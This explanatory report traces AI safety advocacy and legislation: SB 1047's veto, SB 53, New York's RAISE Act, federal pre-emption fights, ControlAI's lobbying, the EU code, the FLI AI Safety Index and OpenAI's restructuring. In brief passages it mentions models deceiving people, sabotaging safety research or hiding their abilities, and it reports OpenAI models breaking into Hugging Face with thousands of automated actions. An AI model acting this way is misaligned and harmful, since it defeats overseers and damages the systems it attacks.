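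The closest test on AI itself is a set of experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which headlines about AI catastrophe raised concern about that risk. But the experiments used news headlines rather than signed statements, and being concerned doesn't necessarily mean supporting a law.

### Why popular policies can rank low with voters

People answering a poll consider one subject at a time and give up nothing by agreeing. Someone who wants AI regulated may want cheaper housing much more, and has only one vote. If both candidates say they favour sensible safeguards, that voter has no reason to choose between them on AI.

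Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey found 51% in favour of a pause, but an estimated 72% of adults worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. That was three years before the Hugging Face breach, and the share has probably fallen since. But much of the newer concern is about the cost of living, including electricity bills. Someone angry about a data centre may vote for a candidate who promises to block it but has no interest in how developers test their models.

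Pollsters can better gauge what matters to voters by asking them to name the most important problem without giving them a list, or to choose between candidates who differ on several issues. Broad but shallow support still helps a politician, because few voters will punish a vote for regulation. It offers less protection against a company that cares strongly about the bill and can pay for advertisements attacking the politician on another subject.

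## How do advocacy groups influence legislation?

Advocacy groups influence legislation by drafting bills, giving lawmakers expert advice, recruiting well-known supporters and getting voters to call their representatives. In California, for example, three groups helped write SB 1047 and persuade both houses of the state legislature to pass it, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

### What SB 1047 would have required

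Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, took up the subject after attending salons where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed AI. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which Scott Alexander compiled largely from anonymous supporters of the bill, gives three co-sponsors most of the credit for the details of SB 1047. In California, a bill's sponsor can be an outside organisation that helps the legislator draft it and then organises support.

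The Center for AI Safety Action Fund brought technical knowledge, and Encode (then Encode Justice) brought a network of young activists. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wants the benefits of AI shared widely, contributed a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Alexander thinks someone made a deal to combine the two sets of policy goals in one bill.

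The bill covered only very large models, those that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and at least $100 million worth of computing power to train, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely.

The California bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological or nuclear weapon, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The state attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations, according to the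 law firm Pillsbury. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million.

Lawmakers had already softened the bill by then. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes that an early version would have created a new state department to enforce the rules, while a later version gave that job to a board within an existing agency. Anthropic asked for further changes, and the legislature limited the attorney general's power to sue over harm that had not yet happened. California State Assembly staff judged what remained "not onerous", partly because developers said they already followed similar procedures.

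### The coalition and the phone campaign

The three co-sponsors of SB 1047 listed the bill's supporters in a joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The list included more than 70 academics, over 120 employees of frontier AI companies, 180 artists, several large unions and the National Organization for Women. Elon Musk praised the bill, and Anthropic called it good on balance.

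Many of these supporters backed the bill for their own reasons. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA worried mainly about companies copying its members' voices and replacing them. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, complained that some of the actors Encode recruited didn't believe in catastrophic risk. Coalition members often have different motives, and legislators count the unions without asking why each one signed. But allies who join for other reasons may leave when a later bill drops the part they care about.

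The press release also counts "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition, which overstates what a poll can show. After opponents published a survey with heavily loaded questions, people from both sides agreed on neutral wording for a better poll. It found that Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, according to Astral Codex Ten. Republicans and technology workers also favoured it.

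The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom then had a month to decide whether to sign it, and the campaign focused on him. More than 4,000 people phoned his office in September, and over 7,000 signed a petition from Accountable Tech, another advocacy group.

The groups' influence on the bill's text is clearer than their influence on the votes. Without them, Wiener might have written a bill on AI safety, but probably not one with these thresholds and a computing cluster. The bill might have passed without the actors and the petition, because Democrats held large majorities in both houses and Wiener was an experienced legislator.

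### The opposition and the veto

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which ran the most aggressive public campaign against it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. A newsletter by the head of a group that fought the bill, From the New World's *Need to Know*, cites open letters against it from academics and start-up founders, with hundreds of signatures. It also emphasizes the Center for AI Safety's links to donors in the effective altruism movement, including Sam Bankman-Fried.

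Some of the criticism was wrong. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, argued that the shutdown requirement would cripple open-source AI, and Pelosi cited her. The Assembly's staff had explained that developers would have to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, so a downloaded copy would contain no kill switch.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and thought a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

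Wiener replied that Newsom was criticising the bill for going both too far and not far enough, and that Newsom's office had not raised these points while there was still time to amend it. Alexander argued that no one in the dispute had asked for small models to be regulated, and that opponents had demanded assurances that they would not be. He suspected that the veto had more to do with donors. Ron Conway, a billionaire investor, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021, and had apparently lobbied against SB 1047.

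That is evidence of access, and Alexander's sources were on the losing side. Newsom had other reasons to hesitate. California is home to most of the leading AI companies, senior members of his own party had told him the bill was bad, and he could point to more than a dozen narrower AI bills he had signed that month. Whatever his reasons, 4,000 calls and a 37-point lead in a poll did not persuade him to sign. Overriding the veto would have required two-thirds of each house. The bill had passed the Assembly with 49 votes, five short of that threshold, and the legislature had not overridden a governor since 1979.

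### SB 53

The veto also gave advocates an opportunity. Newsom appointed a group of experts, including Li, to advise him on frontier AI. The group's final report in June 2025 recommended that developers disclose more about safety, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the same ideas, which made it hard for Newsom to object that the bill lacked expert support.

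The California Legislature lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. They asked for much less than in 2024, then made further concessions. In the summer of 2025, the bill still required independent audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers had to disclose whether they could shut down their models, but did not need to have that ability. Later amendments "to address opposition concerns" removed the audit requirement and raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to another Assembly analysis. The attorney general also lost a proposed power to adjust which developers the law covers.

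The Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It had passed the much stricter SB 1047 by 29 to 9 the year before, so the concessions hardly changed support in the Senate. They did change the position of a few people who could stop the bill or make it safer to sign, above all Newsom. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright, which it had never quite done with SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

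All frontier developers must now publish a report on each new model they release, covering matters such as its intended uses and the restrictions on it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU instead requires developers to send comparable information to regulators. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that they must share their assessments of that risk with the state and report critical incidents. The assessments include risks from models a developer uses only internally, though the law doesn't set a security standard for those models.

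The largest companies were already doing much of this voluntarily. The main change is that a company now breaks the law if it publishes a safety framework and then ignores it. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, equal to 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer subject to all of the law's duties.

Outside checks returned to California law within a year. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that Newsom signed two more bills in 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency designates independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither bill restores the shutdown requirement. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 may have made SB 813 easier to pass, but it can't have inspired the bill, which had been before the legislature since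 2025.

### New York's RAISE Act

Two Democratic legislators, Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, introduced the RAISE Act. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 kept a central idea of SB 1047, a ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations.

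Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The final law kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and created an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Developers' duties under the law begin on 1 January 2027.

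| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Similar to SB 53 |
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audits | Every year | No | No |
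| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute costs, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's law made it easier for Hochul to sign New York's. Developers had argued that every state would write different rules, and she could answer that New York's largely matched a law they already had to obey. Advocates in New York benefited from the work of advocates in California, including the failed campaign of 2024, but Newsom's limits also carried over to New York's law.

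### The fight over pre-emption

As states began to pass such laws, companies that disliked them turned to Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied against the ban on state AI laws, but so did people with far more influence over Republican senators. Forty state attorneys general opposed it, as did 17 Republican governors, who didn't want Washington taking away their powers. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against copying musicians' voices. Child-safety groups fought the ban too. The safety groups helped keep the opposition organised, but with allies like these, the ban might well have failed anyway.

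Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pre-empt state AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They considered attaching pre-emption to the annual defence bill, but gave up again. Donald Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. In *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, The Markup (2025) expected California to suffer most because it had enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state.

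An order like this can discourage states, but it can't repeal their laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns and litigates over privacy, has made that its main argument. It has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI more six months after the order.

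In 2026, members of Congress began to offer safety rules in exchange for pre-empting state AI laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It combined compulsory audits of frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Unions and consumer groups objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). One safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

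Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan took the rules for frontier developers out of the larger draft and introduced them separately as the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements depend on a developer's size. The bill would still set uniform national standards to avoid what its sponsors call a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

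Obernolte, a California Republican, opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Two years later he was sponsoring a bill that included independent audits, which SB 1047 would also have required. State laws that advocates helped pass had given him and the companies a reason to want a federal law soon. Crediting advocates with converting him would be too generous, though, since he has long preferred national rules to state ones.

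### Congress in the autumn of 2026

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The more serious effort was in the Senate, where Democrat Amy Klobuchar, Republican Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, and Republican majority leader John Thune were negotiating a safety bill.

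Their draft went further than either state law. It would have given developers a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government ask a federal court to block a model's release, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). In return, the draft would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

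People close to the negotiations said that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had largely motivated the bill. On 9 September, the day after he resigned, OpenAI also emailed congressional offices to urge them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". So when senators were most willing to act, much of the pressure came from a departing employee and a developer.

Bernie Sanders planned a closed briefing for members of both parties with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. LaCasse reported that more than two dozen advocates from left and right also asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework for testing new models, and that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for its release. The administration was still refusing to release it in early November, according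 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

The Senate talks soon split over how far the bill should go, according to Gold (2026) in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own bill. Trump's continued opposition to regulation made agreement among Republicans harder, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) explained.

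On 29 September, about two weeks after the advocacy groups sent their joint letter to Senate leaders, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was "frustrated" and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. The letter did not keep the talks going, and its signatories may not have wanted it to, since many of them preferred no bill to one that overrode state law.

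In the House, 26 members founded the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November in response to the summer's hacking incidents. George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, chair it with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. According to Smalley, the caucus can arrange briefings by developers and independent experts for members who don't sit on the relevant committees. This gives both advocacy groups and developers a regular audience, although a caucus can't amend bills or summon witnesses.

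Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) see a mandate to deal with AI, citing an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote. The poll asked about AI and data centres together, so some of those voters were probably more concerned about electricity prices than about frontier models.

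Even large majorities may not be enough to pass a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to find four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including 67 senators. Democrats also disagree about which committees should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against it because it would take work away from their committees. Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, lost the Senate leadership contest to Chuck Schumer on 1 December.

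States may act sooner. Lau and colleagues count 30 Democratic governors after the election and six more states under the party's full control. Advocates who spent 2025 defending states' right to make their own AI rules now have more states where they can push for them.

### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligence, starts with the lawmakers and leaves the bill until later. Its method in Britain had four steps:

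1. Staff write to every lawmaker, usually without an introduction.
2. At a meeting, they explain that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and they don't soften the message.
3. They ask the lawmaker to support the campaign publicly.
4. They give members of the public an online tool for writing to their own representatives about the subject.

ControlAI (2026) reports that it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, along with more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. More than 110 British lawmakers, about half of those it briefed in Britain, have backed its campaign, which describes superintelligence as a threat to national security. About 30,000 people in Britain and America have used its tools to send over 160,000 messages. ControlAI did this with fewer than 15 staff, and had one employee each in Canada and Germany.

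All these figures come from ControlAI. The list of supporters is the easiest to check, because a lawmaker who had not agreed could object. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI and extinction are likely to be more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, so the success rate of one in two is less impressive than it looks. The UK Parliament alone has around 1,450 members in its two houses, so even 110 supporters would be fewer than one in ten.

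The case that lobbying changed what lawmakers did is still stronger for ControlAI than for most lobbying. ControlAI says that many of these lawmakers had never heard of the risk before the meeting and that almost no one else was raising it with them. If so, ControlAI probably deserves credit for their signatures. It also claims credit for two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where its staff testified alongside people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute.

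Lawmakers can easily sign a pledge, though, and debates and hearings do not change the law. One of ControlAI's supporters went further and submitted an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill. It would have defined superintelligent AI as systems able to "escape human oversight" and endanger national security, but would not have banned them. As of March 2026, Parliament had not discussed the amendment, and what happened to it afterwards is unclear. Amendments from individual members rarely become law unless the government accepts them, so the views of a few ministers matter more than having 110 supporters.

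ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* sets out plans to expand in the United States and open in every other G7 country. Congress will be harder to influence because American lawmakers hear constantly from AI companies and their opponents, and many depend on donors with a stake in the outcome.

### The European code of practice

The European Union gave civil society a formal role in writing rules for frontier developers. Its AI Act sets general duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, and almost 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and advocacy groups, could comment on the drafts.

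Those duties were nearly much weaker. In November 2023, after lobbying by European AI companies such as Mistral, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves. The Future of Life Institute and others campaigned for binding rules. The European Parliament's negotiators, who already wanted such rules, insisted on them and got most of what they wanted. Advocates could not refuse a deal themselves, but they strengthened the position of the negotiators, who could.

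Taking part in work on the code did not give civil society groups equal influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which track lobbying, complained in 2025 that the big developers had their own workshops with the experts, while civil society groups had fewer chances to speak.

Groups concerned with catastrophe did better than those concerned with rights. An early draft required every major developer to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The final code requires such assessments only for four other risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also generally requires outside evaluators to test the most powerful models, except those similar to models already shown to be safe.

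The choice of experts may have influenced the draft more than the safety groups' written comments did. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the 2023 pause letter and the statement on extinction, chaired the group working on how developers should reduce the most serious risks. He had that role as one of the world's most cited computer scientists, and could get his views into the draft without a campaign.

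OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

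## How do outside groups put pressure on AI companies directly?

Outside groups put pressure on AI companies by publicly grading them, catching them breaking their promises, and persuading people with power over a company to use that power. These methods don't require a new law, but they work best where an existing law gives an official some authority over the company.

### Where the leverage comes from

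A charity can't order a developer to do anything, so it tries to influence people the developer needs, such as staff and customers. Reputation matters most to companies that sell themselves as careful. A bad safety grade is more embarrassing for Anthropic, which attracts staff and customers partly through its safety record, than for a company that never claimed to be cautious.

Skilled staff are hard to replace, and they know things that outsiders don't. In 2024, it emerged that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the clauses, and Anthropic renounced similar ones that July.

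An advocacy group usually can't sue an AI company just because it thinks the company is reckless, since courts mostly hear lawsuits from people who have suffered harm. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they blame on chatbots, and Florida has sued OpenAI, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). An advocacy group can submit its opinion to the judge in someone else's case, or take its evidence to a state attorney general, who can sue.

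Investors have the most direct power over a company but often want it to move faster. Those who want more caution may lack the votes. At Alphabet, which owns Google, and at Meta, the founders hold special shares that give them a majority of the votes.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known attempt to use reputation is a report card, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute hopes that publishing comparable grades will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The fourth edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

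- Risk assessment (6 indicators): how well a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders take part
- Current harms (9): safety benchmark scores, privacy, past incidents and military use
- Safety frameworks (4): the quality of the company's published plan for managing severe risks
- Existential safety (4): whether it has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
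- Governance and accountability (4): its legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers
- Information sharing (10): what it discloses, and how it lobbies on safety laws

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. Most are academics, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but one, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

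| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
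| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Small differences in these grades mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed one by 0.02 points, and the institute lists it as a C+ in one place in its text. If two or three reviewers had each marked one domain slightly higher, OpenAI would have kept the C+ it had in the previous edition. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is much too large to be explained by such small differences in marking.

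### How OpenAI got a C for governance

The reviewers who graded OpenAI's governance had evidence on four indicators, including its legal structure. A non-profit foundation controls the company, and the foundation's safety committee oversees the company's safety practices.

Another was whether outsiders can read the company's whistleblowing policy. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only two of the nine that have published one.

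For the third indicator, the institute's staff scored the quality of that policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five categories. OpenAI got 8 for its reporting channels, 7 for protecting whistleblowers, 6 for investigations, 6 for rules specific to AI and 0 for checking that the system works, an average of 5.4. It earned full marks for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days and to give feedback within three months. No company, including OpenAI, scored anything for monitoring retaliation after an investigation ends. Anthropic averaged 5.7 and Google 5.6.

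The last indicator was how the company had treated people who raised concerns. In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denied. The reviewers also had information about the history of OpenAI's clauses against criticising the company.

Under the grading scale, a C means "basic accountability mechanisms" with limited clarity or inconsistent application, which fairly describes a company with a decent written policy and a disputed record. But the institute sets no weights for the indicators and keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the firing counted against OpenAI, or whether Revanur graded OpenAI's governance, which Encode had campaigned against. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest.

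### How companies responded to the grades

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that let anyone download their models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It said that its customers add the safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine the models. This answers some of the criticism of Mistral's benchmark scores, but it doesn't explain why the company has published no safety framework.

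After the previous edition came out in December 2025, Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety as its models improve, and OpenAI pointed to the research it shares. xAI sent what appeared to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies", according to The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025).

Axios also noted that several reviewers are well known for their fears about advanced AI. Two indicators raise a similar problem by giving companies credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing its 2025 statement against superintelligence. Part of the information-sharing grade therefore measures cooperation with the institute's own campaigns. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say or easily distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*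 (2026) warns business readers that the grades don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and cited how many of them now answer it as evidence. But answering a questionnaire is a small concession, and xAI, which had answered before, didn't this time.

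Whistleblowing policies are a better test because the institute has asked companies to publish them. In the July 2025 edition, only OpenAI had done so, and Anthropic has since published its policy too. This may be partly due to the institute, but California's SB 53 took effect in between. The law requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report safety concerns, so Anthropic had to write down much of its procedure anyway.

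Companies have, however, backed away from their most important promises. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The top three companies still ranked above the others because the reviewers credited them with more thorough testing and a longer record of safety research. A company can therefore rank highest even after going back on a promise, if it does better than its rivals in other areas.

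### How watchdogs check promises

A watchdog needs a written promise from the company, a public record of what the company did, and someone with the power to act if the two differ. SB 53 helps with all three by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

The first prominent test of California's new AI safety law came in February 2026, five weeks after it took effect, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, which Sam Altman said was the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas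 Project saw no evidence that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". It argued that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and said its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted it had no definitive test for this kind of independence and relied on approximate ones.

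Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the original wording didn't look ambiguous to him. He isn't neutral, since Encode co-sponsored the law and was in a separate dispute with OpenAI. But OpenAI's defence has a weakness regardless of his interests, because if a company can wait until the day it releases a model to explain what its promise meant, nobody can hold it to the promise beforehand.

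The approximate tests matter too. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that newer OpenAI models carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours when they broke into Hugging Face in July. The incident shows why a developer should be able to measure how long a model can work alone, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation and had announced no penalty by early December. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's fines, so The Midas Project could do no more than publish its evidence. Even if the group was right, OpenAI could have avoided a breach by amending its framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

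xAI had faced a similar complaint in 2025. It released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, soon after publishing a safety policy in August, and broke the policy's terms, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so the promise was purely voluntary and the only penalty was bad publicity.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

Outside groups had far more leverage over OpenAI's legal structure, because the company needed officials' cooperation to change it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people) benefits all of humanity. It later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary, which the charity controlled. Investors' earnings were capped, and the charity was entitled to any profits above the cap.

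In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its parent charity's control of the company. The company would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The charity would receive shares and spend the proceeds on other good causes. OpenAI said it needed the change to attract investment.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. The advocacy group Encode filed a brief supporting his request for an order to block the conversion while the case went on. Encode argued that the public had an interest in keeping a charity in charge of such a powerful technology. The judge refused the order in March 2025.

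The following month, former OpenAI employees, law professors and others sent an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware, and state attorneys general supervise charities' assets on the public's behalf. The signatories argued that the plan was illegal and would remove the safeguards that let the charity, and through it the attorneys general, hold the company to its mission. A separate coalition of more than 50 California charities and unions asked the state's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

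In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its charity would keep control of the company after all. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The company would still become a public benefit corporation and abolish the cap on profits.

The attorneys general let the revised plan go ahead in October 2025. In return, OpenAI accepted these conditions:

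- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and not the interests of shareholders.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board, though he may observe its meetings.
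- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.
- OpenAI stays in California.

The foundation also received shares then worth about $130 billion, and will get more if the company's value rises far enough.

The campaigners won their main demand, that the charity should stay in control, but they probably couldn't have won it alone. The attorneys general had the legal authority. OpenAI was also short of time, because its lead investor, SoftBank, could have cut a $40 billion funding round to $20 billion if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of the year. The open letters gave the officials a detailed legal argument and made it politically harder for them to approve the plan without scrutiny.

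The victory's importance depends on whether the foundation will ever overrule the company. At the time of the settlement, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that this left the charity in control in name only. Still, the committee can stop a release, and no other frontier developer has given a charity's committee that power in an agreement with state officials.

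Musk's lawsuit left the settlement in place. He had asked for the conversion to be reversed and roughly $150 billion returned to the charity. In May 2026, a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to coverage collected by Encode. The jury did not decide whether the conversion was lawful.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

While its restructuring was under negotiation, OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from several of its critics. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to Nathan Calvin's home. California's legislature was then in the last weeks of debating SB 53, which Calvin's group, Encode, was sponsoring.

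According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI wanted private communications about the bill and information on the groups' contacts and funders, especially Musk. The Midas Project received a nearly identical demand, which covered its communications with journalists. Both groups called the demands intimidation.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know whether it had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that sheriffs routinely deliver subpoenas and that OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53, only asked for it to match other standards. The AI Safety Index's reviewers, who included Revanur, listed OpenAI as an opponent of the bill.

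OpenAI had some grounds for asking about Musk, because Encode had filed a brief supporting him. Both groups denied that he funded them. OpenAI's demand for correspondence about SB 53 is much harder to justify, since the bill had nothing to do with whether a charity could give up control of a company. Even Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

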